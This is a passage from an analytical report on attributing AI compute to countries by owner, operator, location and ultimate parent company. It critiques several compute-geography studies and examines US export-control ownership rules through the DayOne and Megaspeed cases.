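Property records would not help much either, because hyperscalers lease about 40% of their data center capacity, according to Synergy's figures in Computer Weekly's *Hyperscaler datacentres set to dominate by 2031*. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own or co-own the site. Oracle reportedly buys all the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Counting by chip owner therefore assigns the compute to Oracle, even though its name might not appear on the deeds.

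### Joint ventures, leases and collateral

Epoch AI aims to show which companies control AI compute, and it warns readers not to use its figures to value the companies' assets. It assigns a joint venture to one technology company, and it treats special purpose vehicles (companies that exist only to hold particular assets) the same way. It will apply the same rule to Meta's Hyperion data center.

The alternative is to divide each site's compute among its owners by stake. If a foreign investor held 40% of a site with 500,000 H100e that was otherwise counted as American, the American total would fall by 200,000 H100e, or 1% of the world total at the end of 2025. But investors often keep their exact stakes private, and a minority investor in a data center rarely has any say over what runs there.

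When chips are leased, their legal owner can be a company that has nothing to do with AI. In January 2026 the New York asset manager Apollo (2026) announced that its funds had led a $3.5 billion financing for the investment fund Valor Compute Infrastructure. The fund was spending $5.4 billion on data center equipment, including Nvidia GB200 chips, and leasing it to a subsidiary of xAI. Nvidia is one of the fund's investors, so it indirectly owns part of the chips it sold. State Street's *VCI Asset Holdings 2*, a summary of the debt for investors, describes a newly created company that buys the chips directly from the manufacturer and leases them out for five years.

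Outside investors own part of the compute at Colossus 2, xAI's second large data center, but Epoch AI assigns all of it to xAI "for simplicity". A count by legal title would assign the investors' part to them, and the fund VCI Asset Holdings might appear on a list of the world's AI powers. That would be strange, because the fund doesn't run the machines or choose who uses them. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, does both. According to its share prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), SpaceX has rented part of Colossus and Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. A single chip there could have a fund as its legal owner, SpaceX as its operator and Anthropic as its user.

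All of these companies are American, so the US share is the same whichever one counts as the owner. If the lessor were, say, an Emirati fund, counting by legal title would make the chips Emirati, even though an American company would run them in Tennessee.

Leases are getting bigger. On December 1, 2026, SpaceX signed one with an Apollo-managed company that will buy up to $51.3 billion of chips and related equipment, according to *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs* (Second Order by TKN, 2026). A credit rating agency does not expect the debt to appear on SpaceX's balance sheet, *SpaceX raises $44B for Nvidia chips through SPV* (UA.News) reports, citing CNBC. Such deals could also weaken Epoch AI's method, because its check on Meta works only if a company's chip purchases show up in its capital spending, and they may not when a separate company buys the chips.

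Chips pledged as collateral raise a different problem, because the borrower usually keeps and controls them but could lose them if it stops paying. CoreWeave is arranging a $4.3 billion loan backed by chips that serve a contract with Meta, and it usually places such loans in special purpose vehicles. If it defaulted, the lenders could claim the chips and would probably sell them or lease them to someone else. One of CoreWeave's bonds was yielding more than 16% at the start of December, which shows that bond investors take the risk of default seriously. CoreWeave held about 4% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, a large enough share for its creditors' nationality to matter.

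Epoch AI's choices in these cases are sensible given its aim, but it uses the word "owner" loosely. It counts chips that xAI leases from a fund as xAI's, but chips that OpenAI rents from Oracle as Oracle's. Both times it picks the company that runs the machines, so its count by owner is partly a count by operator.

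## Counting compute by who operates the data center

An operator count assigns a data center to the home country of the company that runs it or sells cloud service from it. It includes chips that countries have already imported, which export controls on new shipments do not cover, and it focuses on the company that can cut off a customer. However, operators of foreign data centers are often hard to identify from public sources.

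Two research groups have tried to count compute by operator. Richardson and colleagues listed data center projects worldwide, country by country, and then looked for the operators. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu chose nine cloud companies and listed their sites.

### Searching country by country

Richardson and colleagues left out the United States because they wanted to measure the share of compute abroad that American companies run. For every other country, they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about the country's "sovereign compute projects", listing supercomputers and deals with big companies among the examples. If Perplexity found nothing clear, they searched Google and industry databases. They took no data from Perplexity's summaries and checked every entry by hand. By the third quarter of 2024, they had 775 projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion.

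Richardson and colleagues circulated the paper in August 2025 and published it in July 2026 in the proceedings of IASEAI, a conference on AI safety and ethics. The main figure is the same in both versions and describes data centers as they were in 2024.

The wording of the question probably affected the sample. A search for "sovereign" compute brings up projects that governments have announced or sponsored. A building that Amazon adds to an existing cluster in Frankfurt might not appear, which would make the American share too low. A planned billion dollars also counts as much as a billion already spent. About 12% of the projects had run into reported delays, cancellations or other serious trouble.

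To identify operators, Richardson and colleagues started with a list of companies that they treated as operators by default:

- ten American entries: Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, IBM, Equinix, Dell, VMware, Raxio Group/Roha Group and Gennext Technologies
- twelve Chinese companies: Huawei, Alibaba, Baidu, China Mobile, China Telecom, China Unicom, Lenovo, ZTE, Inspur, Sugon, 21Vianet and ByteDance
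- four from elsewhere: Paratus, Orange, Telefónica and OVH

They then checked each appearance and removed companies that had provided only money or hardware. This step matters for Dell and Huawei, which sell servers to data centers that others run. Tencent is missing from the list, although the paper names it as one of China's two leading cloud providers.

The definition is broad enough to include Equinix, an American company that mainly rents out space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own servers. If a German bank keeps its AI chips in an Equinix building in Frankfurt, the project counts as having an American operator, even though Equinix can't log in to the bank's machines.

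The definition also allows a project to have two operators from different countries, yet the shares of investment in the results add up to exactly 100%. This seems to be because Richardson and colleagues first separate out the projects with American or Chinese operators, then look for domestic operators only among the rest. The hypothetical Dublin site, with its Irish landlord and American cloud company, would count as American, and the landlord would not appear in the results.

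### American operators abroad

Richardson and colleagues report each group's share of projects and its share of investment value, first for the whole sample and then for projects with reported AI uses:

| Operator | All projects | All value | AI projects | AI value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Chinese, outside China only | 6% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
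| Domestic | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

(The third row is part of the second, and the domestic row leaves out Chinese companies in China.)

American companies operate a much larger share of projects by value than by number because their projects are large. They run about 140, worth roughly $173 billion in total, or $1.2 billion each on average. The roughly 410 projects with no identified operator average a little over $300 million.

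The zeros may partly reflect missing data. About 90 projects have a foreign operator that is neither American nor Chinese, and together they account for less than 0.5% of the value, or under $20 million each on average. Some may be that small, but Richardson and colleagues found no investment figure for many projects in the sample, and a project without one adds nothing to its operator's share, however large it is.

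In 26 countries, American companies were the only operators with recorded investment. Chinese companies were the only ones in eight countries, mostly in Africa and South Asia, including Ghana, Zambia, Senegal and Bangladesh. Only Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia had recorded investment from both. American companies usually had the larger share in these five countries, but the shares were equal in Namibia.

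### Projects with no identified operator

The headline estimate, that the US government could claim jurisdiction over 76% of global compute, counts data centers inside the United States by location rather than operator. It adds 48% of the compute abroad to the 54% of hyperscale capacity that is in the United States, so a data center that a Japanese company runs in Virginia counts as American.

The bigger problem is the 48%. It is the American share of all the investment in the sample, including the 36% with no identified operator, so the formula treats every one of those unidentified operators as foreign. Richardson and colleagues point out that this may understate the American role. Among the projects whose operator they could identify, American companies have 48 ÷ 64, or 75%, of the value. If the unidentified projects follow the same pattern, the estimate becomes

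0.54 + (0.46 × 0.75) = 0.885

or about 88%. If American companies run all of them, the American share abroad is 84% and the total is about 93%.

The 75% is probably too high for the unidentified projects. Richardson and colleagues started from a list of famous companies, and a government that signs a deal with Microsoft tends to announce it, so the operators they failed to identify are more likely to be local telecom companies, ministries or universities. The unidentified projects are also about a quarter the size of the American ones on average, which suggests the same thing.

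Some developers build data centers for a cloud company that they don't name, and planned projects may not have an operator yet. Hyperscalers lease much of their capacity from landlords, so some of the projects with no identified operator must be theirs.

Project counts give a figure in between. American companies run 18 of every 48 projects with an identified operator, or about 38%. Giving them 38% of the value of projects with no identified operator brings their share abroad to about 62%, and the total to 82%.

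The paper also gives a rough upper limit on the share run by American operators. An American company was the operator, owner, financial sponsor or hardware supplier in projects worth 68% of the value abroad. If those records were complete, American operators could have at most 68% of the value abroad and at most 85% overall. But the records can't be complete, because an article that doesn't name the operator may not name the owner or supplier either.

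### The missing Chinese data centers

The thin data on China cause an error in the opposite direction, because American companies run few data centers there. In Richardson and colleagues' figures, Chinese companies operating inside China make up about 4% of investment value, but by Synergy's count China has about 15% of the world's hyperscale capacity, or about a third of the capacity outside the United States. The figures for AI are worse, with Chinese companies at 0% of investment, although China has received about 10% of the world's AI compute.

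Synergy's figures allow a rough correction. Of the 46% of capacity outside the United States, 15 points are in China and 31 are elsewhere. Assume that American companies operate nothing in China. Outside China, they have 48 of the remaining 96 points of investment in the sample, or 50%. If none of the unidentified operators are American, the total is

0.54 + (0.15 × 0) + (0.31 × 0.50) = 0.695

or about 70%. The same correction can be made for each assumption about the unidentified operators:

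| Assumption about unidentified operators | US share of value abroad | Total | Total with China corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None are American | 48% | 76% | 70% |
| Same mix as identified ones, by number | 62% | 82% | 74% |
| Same mix as identified ones, by value | 75% | 88% | 79% |
| All are American | 84% | 93% | 81% |

The two middle rows of the last column seem the most plausible, so the published 76% is probably about right for hyperscale capacity. This is partly luck, because treating unidentified operators as foreign makes the estimate too low, missing most of China makes it too high, and the two errors are of similar size. The correction is approximate because some of the unidentified projects may be in China, in which case American companies would have a larger share of what remains.

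For AI compute the figure should be higher. Richardson and colleagues put it at 80%, using the American share of AI investment (56%) with the same 54%. Epoch AI's customs count is a better starting point for AI. If American companies operate nothing in China and 56% of the AI compute in the other countries, which have 18% of the world total, the result is

0.72 + (0.18 × 0.56) = 0.82

If every unidentified AI operator is American, the American share of compute is 87%. The range is much narrower than for hyperscale capacity because only 18% of the compute depends on this assumption. However, the investment data stop in 2024, and most of the chips in the customs count arrived later.

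### How much is foreign-operated

Richardson and colleagues also write that, measured by investment value, foreign companies operate about 53% of data centers outside the United States, and only 11% have a confirmed domestic operator. This claim is more relevant to a government that wants to know how much of the world's compute is under foreign control, but it doesn't quite match the paper's own results.

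The 53% appears to be the American 48% plus the Chinese 5%, with nothing from other foreign operators. But the Chinese 5% includes Chinese companies operating in China, where they are domestic. Only 1% is outside China. The foreign share is therefore

48 + 1 + 0 = 49%

and the domestic share goes up from 11% to about 15%. By number of projects, foreign companies operate about 36%.

The correction changes the overall result little. Foreign companies still operate about 77% of the investment, by value, that has an identified operator. But the correction means the paper shows only that foreign companies run a majority of the investment with a known operator, not a majority of all investment outside the United States.

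Richardson and colleagues make a similar slip when they discuss American policy. They say that 52% of the value does not use American operators, and that the United States has few ways to influence those data centers apart from export controls. But they know of a non-American operator for only about 16%. The operators of the other 36% are unknown, and American companies could already be running some of it.

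### Starting from the cloud companies

Hawkins and colleagues avoided the problem of unidentified operators by choosing the operators first. They selected nine public cloud providers that together have about 70% of the global market: Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the United States, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China, and Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud from Europe. The European companies are small by global standards, but the study included them because they matter in their own region and European governments want to support them.

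*Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which comes from a project with the OECD. The data come from each provider's public website and customer interface. A 2023 pilot with six providers found 187 cloud regions. The later study, with nine providers, found 225 at the end of 2024, of which 132 had AI chips.

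According to the NZ Herald, which reprinted a New York Times article on the Oxford data, American companies ran 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. The American share is therefore 66% by operator, compared with 20% by location.

The European Union's count falls the most when regions are counted by operator instead of location. It has 27 regions on its territory, but European companies run six regions in total. Even if all six are in the EU, foreign companies run at least 21 of the 27. The United States' count rises, because American companies run 63 regions abroad and 24 at home.

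The same subtraction shows that other countries' companies run two of the 26 regions in the United States. This is some support for treating everything inside the United States as American, as Richardson and colleagues do, although the count doesn't account for the size of the regions. The subtraction also leaves two of China's 22 regions without a Chinese operator, possibly because of how the researchers treated Hong Kong.

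American companies run 61 to 63 of the 84 regions with AI chips outside the United States and China, or about 75%, very close to the American share of identified value in Richardson and colleagues' sample. The agreement isn't strong evidence, because both figures cover only operators researchers already knew about. Hawkins and colleagues could not have found an Indian or Korean provider, since none was on their list.

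### Three levels of sovereignty

Hawkins and colleagues use these data to assess which countries meet each of their three levels of "compute sovereignty": data centers on their territory, ownership of those data centers, and supply of the chips. Very few countries meet more than the first level.

| Level | Countries that pass |
|---|---|
| AI chips on the territory | 33 |
| Chips suited to training, on the territory | 24 |
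| Data centers at home that domestic cloud companies run | United States, China, a handful of European countries |
| Chips from domestic suppliers | United States, China |

The other nine of the 33 countries have only chips suited to running finished models. In the study, Brazil is the only South American country with any public cloud AI chips, and South Africa is the only African one.

The results for cloud companies depend heavily on the choice of nine providers. These are headquartered in the United States, China, France, Germany and Switzerland, so no other country could pass, whatever its own companies had built. ITPro quotes the study's caveat that smaller local providers outside the census may contribute meaningfully to their home markets. As a rough indication of how much, about 80 projects in Richardson and colleagues' sample, worth $40 billion, have a domestic operator, excluding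 China's own. In countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa, they also found more than $10 billion of projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator. Some of those countries might pass with a longer list of providers.

Britain is a clearer case of a country where foreign companies control the chips. In the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI*, researcher Amro Awad says that the country has substantial compute on its soil, but that foreign cloud providers own nearly all of it and operate it through a "control plane". This is the software that a provider uses to start and stop machines and decide who can use them. An engineer can work it from another country, so the operator's nationality matters even when the building, the staff and the electricity are all British.

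Hawkins and colleagues argue that the right level depends on what a government wants, and they don't rank the levels. Having data centers at home makes supply more secure, but the country also has to provide the electricity, water and land. A country mainly worried about losing access in a crisis might accept that burden even if the operator is foreign. A country worried about a foreign government's orders to that operator would gain little from having the data centers at home.

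### Where the chips come from

Counting by the chip designer's nationality gives the most lopsided result. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a summary of the Oxford data, reports that American companies supply more than 95% of the world's AI accelerators, and that only the United States and China have domestic suppliers. However, the Oxford method records which chips are available in each region and not how many, so it can't measure what share of the world's chips American companies supply.

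Chinese cloud companies also depend on American chips, at least abroad. Of the 19 regions they run outside China, 16 use Nvidia chips, which the companies bought before US restrictions stopped them. Such a region in Singapore would be Singaporean by territory, Chinese by operator and American by chip designer. It would also be Taiwanese by place of manufacture, since Taiwan makes most of the chips.

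The chip designer's nationality helps predict who can add compute. It matters much less for installed chips, which keep working after an export ban, so it makes sense to leave it out when counting who runs the machines today.

### What each study leaves out

The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* distinguishes three kinds of AI compute: public clouds, private clusters and government-funded facilities. The cloud census covers only public clouds, so it omits Meta's compute, which Meta uses mostly for itself, as well as xAI's Colossus and national supercomputers at universities. It also omits Oracle and CoreWeave, which sell cloud service but aren't among the nine providers it covers. Most of the missing compute is American, which suggests that the American share of the world's AI compute by operator is well above 66%.

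Richardson and colleagues include government supercomputers and private data centers, and they weight projects by investment, which gives some measure of size. But they have no operator listed for more than half of their projects and almost no information on China.

Neither study covers the large projects of the last two years. The closest thing to an update is *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of 185 government-backed AI projects from the Washington think tank CNAS, with data up to June 2026. About 59% of the projects are for infrastructure such as data centers and supercomputers. More than three-fifths of all the projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those have an American one, so American companies take part in about half. But a partner may be a chip supplier or a consultant, so this share is much closer to Richardson and colleagues' "any role" figures than to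 a count of operators.

The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% in April 2026 to 37% in the August update. Governments may be relying more on their own companies or disclosing less. As with the unidentified operators, the public data don't show which.

The individual entries are more informative because CNAS often gives each partner's role. For example, a French public computing center hosts and operates Adastra2, a small system of 112 AMD chips in Montpellier. The system is French if counted by operator but American if counted by chip designer.

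The Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud is harder to classify because Core42, part of the Emirati company G42, provides the underlying infrastructure, while the American company Oracle is the cloud provider and operator. The project has more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips and a budget of $3.54 billion, and an Abu Dhabi government department sponsors it to keep official data in the emirate. Richardson and colleagues give priority to American and Chinese operators, so their method would count the whole $3.54 billion as American.

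## Tracing an operator to its ultimate parent

Turning counts by owner or operator into national shares requires assigning each company to a country. This is easy for Microsoft but much harder for some companies that run data centers in Southeast Asia, whose registration, head office and main shareholder may be in three different places.

### Three tests of nationality

A company's place of incorporation is the country under whose law it is registered. This is easy to check but often uninformative, because founders choose where to register for reasons such as tax and the preferences of foreign investors. GDS Holdings, one of China's largest data center companies, lists the Cayman Islands as its place of incorporation and an address in Pudong, Shanghai, as its main office on the cover page of its *Form F-3 Registration Statement* (2021). Counting by incorporation would assign its compute to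 the Cayman Islands.

The headquarters test assigns a company to the place from which its managers run it. This fits GDS better, but it ignores a subsidiary's parent. A Singapore company with its own managers and offices there is headquartered in Singapore even if a Shanghai company owns all of it.

The ultimate parent test attributes an operator's compute to the country where the company at the top of its ownership chain has its headquarters.

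The tests give the same country for most hyperscalers, but not for DayOne, which has most of its business in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. According to The Business Times' *Singapore data centre operator DayOne opts for US IPO*, GDS set the company up in Singapore in 2022 to expand outside mainland China, and held 52.7% of it until late 2024. Maples Group's *迈普思集团为 DayOne Data Centres Limited的10亿美元B轮融资提供法律咨询服务* (2025) describes the law firm as DayOne's Cayman Islands counsel, which suggests that DayOne is a Cayman company. So in the autumn of 2024 DayOne was Singaporean by headquarters, Chinese by ultimate parent and probably Caymanian by incorporation. It was not Malaysian by any of these tests, although Malaysia brought in 87% of its revenue in the first half of 2026.

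### The tracing procedure

To find an ultimate parent, an analyst can go through these steps:

1. Identify the legal entity that runs the site. A brand name isn't enough, because several companies may use it.
2. Find out who holds its shares and votes.
3. If one holder has control, move up to that holder and repeat step 2.
4. Stop at a company that no other company controls.
5. Record the country of that company's headquarters.

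For the hypothetical Dublin site, the entity to trace is the Irish subsidiary. Suppose a Dutch holding company owns all of it, and an American company listed in New York owns all of the Dutch company. The American company's largest shareholder is a fund manager with 8%, which isn't control, so the search stops at the American company and the site counts as American by ultimate parent.

Step 2 takes the most work. Listed companies publish the names of their large shareholders, and a company that wants to list has to describe them in a prospectus. Some countries have open company registers. A free global database also lists legal entity identifiers, the codes that financial firms use to tell companies apart, and many of its entries name the parent that includes the company in its accounts. Private companies in places with closed registers are hard to trace.

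Multiplying the ownership percentages along a chain doesn't show who has control. If company A owns 60% of B, and B owns 60% of C, then A has a claim on only 36% of C's profits. But A picks B's directors, who decide how B votes in C, so A controls C.

### What counts as control

More than half of the votes is the clearest case, since in most companies a simple majority can elect the board.

Votes don't always match shares. A founder who owns 5% of a company's shares, with 20 votes per share, has 51% of the votes if all other shares carry one vote each. GDS Holdings has a structure of this general kind. The front page of its *Announcement of the Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) describes it as "controlled through weighted voting rights", so a list of its shareholders by percentage of shares would be misleading about who controls it. Weighted votes usually belong to a founder, who has no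 headquarters, so a count of companies can stop at the company the founder controls.

Control can also come from a contract. Chinese law restricts foreign ownership in the internet sector, so Chinese internet companies that list abroad often have a Cayman holding company that owns no shares in the Chinese firm holding the operating licenses. Contracts give the holding company the licensed firm's profits and the power to make its decisions. A search that follows only shares would end at the few individuals who own the licensed firm on paper.

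If three funds belonging to the same government each hold 20% of an operator, none of them controls it but the government does, so an analyst should add their stakes together. A government can also hold a "golden share", which carries special vetoes. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the American government got one that lets it block a move of the headquarters out of Pittsburgh. U.S. Steel still has a Japanese parent, because the golden share lets the American government stop particular decisions but not run the company.

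Often no shareholder controls the company. The analyst can then treat the company as its own ultimate parent, use the country of the largest shareholder, or divide the compute among shareholders by stake. The first option is the usual choice and I think the best, because a shareholder with 15% normally can't give orders, and because stakes change more often than headquarters do. But it makes the result depend on a threshold. If a foreign parent cuts its stake from 51% to 49%, the company is assigned to a different country, even though its managers, customers and machines may all stay the same.

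### How official statistics do it

Government statisticians have the same problem with foreign investment. Suppose the American company in the Dublin example invests €1 billion in its data center through the Dutch holding company. Ireland's figures by immediate investor show €1 billion from the Netherlands. The OECD's guidelines for investment statistics recommend a second set of figures by ultimate investor. Statisticians find the ultimate investor by going up the ownership chain until they reach one in which nobody holds more than half of the votes. In the second set, the €1 billion comes from the United States, and Ireland's total is unchanged.

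UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, estimated in 2016 that more than 40% of multinational companies' foreign affiliates were held through chains of owners in several countries, with an average of three jurisdictions per chain.

A compute count shouldn't copy the way the OECD method assigns a country to the ultimate investor. The method uses the investor's residence, which for a holding company with no real offices generally means its place of incorporation. An ownership chain that ends with a Cayman company can therefore be attributed to the Cayman Islands, even if the people who run the group work in Shanghai.

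Eurostat's figures on foreign-controlled companies are a closer model because they measure activity instead of money. If an American parent controls an Irish company of 500 employees with 60% of the votes, all 500 count as working under American control, not 300. Epoch AI does much the same when it assigns a joint venture's chips to one technology company.

International banking statistics show how to publish two counts side by side. The Bank for International Settlements collects lending figures from banks around the world. Its locational statistics go by the residence of the lending office, so a loan from a Japanese bank's London office counts as British. Its consolidated statistics go by the bank's nationality, so the same loan counts as Japanese. They also leave out loans between offices of the same bank, to avoid counting money twice as it moves through the group. A compute count would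 need a similar rule for a subsidiary that buys chips and rents them to its own parent.

The consolidated statistics also assign loans in two ways, one by the country of the immediate borrower and the other by the country of whoever would finally have to repay, such as a parent that guaranteed the debt. Nobody expects the versions to match, because an economist worried about the London property market needs different figures from one worried about Japanese banks. Compute has no equivalent statistics. Different researchers count it by location and by owner, using different data, so nobody can tell exactly how much of a gap between the counts comes from the attribution rule.

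### The American headquarters rule

Since November 17, 2023, US export law has required a license to send advanced AI chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule covers a Singapore company with a Shanghai parent. It also covers a company headquartered in Shanghai that belongs to a German group, which a count by ultimate parent alone would classify as German.

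For about a year, some exporters were unsure whether the requirement still held. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm, explains that BIS moved it into the January 2025 framework on AI chips and then announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce that framework. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance that the license requirement still applied everywhere outside the United States, because it was older than the framework and depended on the buyer rather than the destination. BIS added that genuine data center operators did not have to stop using or servicing chips they already had.

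Crowell & Moring advise exporters to research who ultimately owns their customers, wherever those customers operate. But in their account of the rule and the guidance, they do not define "headquartered" or give a percentage at which a shareholder becomes a parent. This matters a lot for companies with offices in two countries or a 40% shareholder.

In *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), a case about which courts can hear a lawsuit, the US Supreme Court held that a company's principal place of business is where its officers direct, control and coordinate its activities, not an office that directors visit only for board meetings. By that standard, a company that rented a floor in Singapore would still have its principal place of business in Shenzhen if its executives kept running it from there. BIS isn't bound to use this test, but it's a sensible one for analysts, who can apply it using public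 information about where executives live and work.

The headquarters test gives companies a reason to move their headquarters. Semafor describes growing scrutiny of businesses of Chinese origin that make Singapore their international base, a practice critics call "Singapore-washing". Moving a head office there doesn't get around the rule if the company still has a Chinese parent. But if the parent has also sold down its stake, both halves of the test place the company in Singapore.

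The November 2026 rule on remote access applies the same two-part test to customers who rent chips, so its scope depends on the same undefined terms.

### The Affiliates Rule

A separate American rule sets an ownership percentage, but BIS has suspended it. It concerns the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, whose members need a license to receive American goods. Until 2025, a listing covered a company and its branches in the same country, but not legally distinct subsidiaries. So a listed company could set up a new subsidiary and keep buying until BIS noticed and listed it too.

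The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) automatically extends the restrictions on listed companies to any foreign company in which they own at least 50%. The US Treasury already used this threshold for financial sanctions. The rule adds stakes together, so a company owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another is covered even if neither controls it. It also counts stakes held by companies that are covered because of their owners. If a listed company owns 60% of a subsidiary that owns 60% of another company, both are covered.

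This gives different results from the headquarters rule. The table applies both rules to a company headquartered in Singapore, assuming that "parent" means a majority owner and that no owner outside the table affects the result.

| Who owns the Singapore company | Headquarters rule | Affiliates Rule |
|---|---|---|
| A Shanghai company that isn't listed, 100% | Covered | Not covered |
| Two unrelated listed Chinese companies, 30% and 25% | Not covered | Covered |
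| A listed Chinese company, 60% | Covered | Covered |
| A listed Chinese company, 40% | Not covered | Not covered, but a warning sign |

The last case is a warning sign because BIS told exporters to look harder at customers in which a listed company has a large minority stake or shares board members. Exporters who can't work out the ownership percentage have to resolve the question, apply for a license or find an exception before shipping. They can be liable for getting the ownership wrong even if they didn't know.

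Tracing owners on this scale is difficult. Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks Across Industries* (2026) warns that no commercial screening tool adds up the stakes held by owners on different American lists, and that European privacy law and China's law against foreign sanctions may forbid companies from collecting the ownership data. Tracing is harder still for researchers, because they can't demand documents from a customer as an exporter can.

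BIS suspended the rule on November 10, 2025, six weeks after publishing it. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) estimated that the suspension would reduce license applications by 245 over the year, and set the rule to return automatically in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed its return to January 10, 2027, so in early December 2026 the old standard applies and BIS still has to list legally distinct subsidiaries one by one.

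Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) links the new date to the trade truce in which the United States suspended the rule and China suspended its limits on rare earth exports. The firm stresses that the suspension isn't a repeal and advises that exporters still have a duty to investigate unclear ownership. That duty seems doubtful, since BIS has also suspended the part of the regulations that listed unclear ownership as a warning sign.

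### DayOne after GDS

GDS's stake in DayOne fell from 52.7% to 35.6% on December 31, 2024, when a funding round led by the American investment firm Coatue closed. The company, until then called GDS International, took the name DayOne the next month. Asia Tech Review's *DayOne* credits the round with giving the business the ownership structure to become independent. Under a majority test, DayOne changed from Chinese to Singaporean on the day the round closed.

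A 35.6% stake can still be enough to win votes, because it is a majority of the votes cast if holders of only 70% of the shares take part. Turnout that low happens in listed companies with many small shareholders. It is less likely in a private company with a few large investors, who usually vote and often negotiate vetoes. DayOne was therefore probably not under GDS's control during 2025, but an analyst would have needed the shareholder agreements to be sure.

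After another funding round and a share buyback, GDS now holds 19.4% of DayOne. Coatue and the investment firm Hillhouse hold about 19.5% each, according to *数据中心建造商 DayOne 冲刺纳斯达克* (杨, 2026), an article on the prospectus DayOne filed for a New York stock market listing. DayOne (2026) also names those two firms as its largest shareholders and calls itself "Singapore-headquartered". In its results for the first quarter of 2026, GDS Holdings (2026) treats DayOne as an equity-method investment, the accounting category for companies that an investor influences but does not control. If GDS controlled DayOne, it would normally have to include all of DayOne's revenue and debt in its own accounts.

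Nobody has a majority, so the result depends on the rule for companies without a controlling owner. DayOne had 962 megawatts of data center capacity in service in September 2026, which the possible rules would divide like this:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| DayOne is its own parent | Singapore 962 MW |
| Largest shareholder | A tie between Coatue and Hillhouse |
| Split by stake | GDS 187 MW, Coatue 188 MW, Hillhouse 188 MW, others 400 MW |
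| Company it came from | China 962 MW |

Using the largest shareholder is clearly a bad rule here, because the assigned country could change if somebody sold a few shares. Splitting by stake looks more precise, but it requires assigning Hillhouse a nationality. The Chinese investor Zhang Lei founded the firm in Beijing with money from Yale University's endowment, and it invests for clients in many countries. Even if Hillhouse counts as Chinese, it and GDS together hold 38.9%, so other Chinese investors would need at least 11.1% for the Chinese total to reach half. Boyu Capital, another shareholder, is a Chinese private equity firm, but The Business Times does not give the size of its stake.

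On this evidence, DayOne should count as Singaporean under the ultimate parent test. Its origins are a reason to look closely at its board and contracts, but they don't show that GDS can still give it orders. The listing will probably weaken its link to GDS further. Reuters reported in February that DayOne hoped to raise up to $5 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion. If that valuation includes the new money and all of the shares sold are new, GDS's stake will fall to about 14.6%.

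Many counts would leave out DayOne because it rents out space, power and cooling, usually under contracts of 10 to 15 years, and its customers install their own servers. Its nationality affects a count by operator only if the count treats landlords as operators, as Richardson and colleagues do with Equinix. Their default list of Chinese operators left out GDS, which still held a majority of DayOne when they finished collecting data in 2024. If their search found any of DayOne's projects in Malaysia, their method would not automatically have counted them as Chinese.

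### Megaspeed's missing owners

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is harder to trace than DayOne because it has not published a prospectus. US authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether it diverted Nvidia chips to China. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware through its affiliates by November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. ChinaTalk cites reports of at least $7.5 billion.

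On November 23, 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. The Straits Times describes how they are related:

| Company | Based in | Relation to Megaspeed |
|---|---|---|
| Swiftdata | Singapore | Parent |
| Megaspeed International | Singapore | The company itself |
| MSFusion | Malaysia | Subsidiary |
| Speedmatrix | Malaysia | Subsidiary |
| PT Megaspeed International | Malaysia | Subsidiary |
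| Megaspeed (Thailand) | Thailand | Subsidiary |
| Apex Enterprise Solutions | Singapore | Belongs to Alibaba; had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix |

Even the simple columns can be ambiguous. Indonesian company names normally begin with "PT", so PT Megaspeed International may be registered in Indonesia but have its address in Malaysia.

The ownership trail runs from the subsidiaries to Megaspeed and then to Swiftdata, which is also in Singapore. Press accounts of the listing don't cover who controls Swiftdata. Singapore requires companies to keep a register of the people who control them, but only government agencies can see it. Bloomberg called Megaspeed a "spinoff of a Chinese gaming enterprise". That doesn't establish who owns Megaspeed today, because a parent that spins off a business may keep a majority of it, keep a small stake, or sell it completely.

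If Swiftdata is Megaspeed's ultimate parent and its managers run it from Singapore, the headquarters rule didn't apply to Megaspeed's purchases. If a Chinese company controls Swiftdata, Nvidia's sales needed licenses. Diverting the chips to China without a license would be illegal in either case. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said Nvidia was selling to "obviously pass-through shell companies", according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*. Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls.

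BIS put the companies on the Entity List because it saw a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorized users, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. BIS didn't list them for being Chinese, so the listing doesn't resolve the question of who owns them. Suppliers now need a license to send items subject to US export rules to any of the seven, and BIS will normally refuse it, whoever owns the company.

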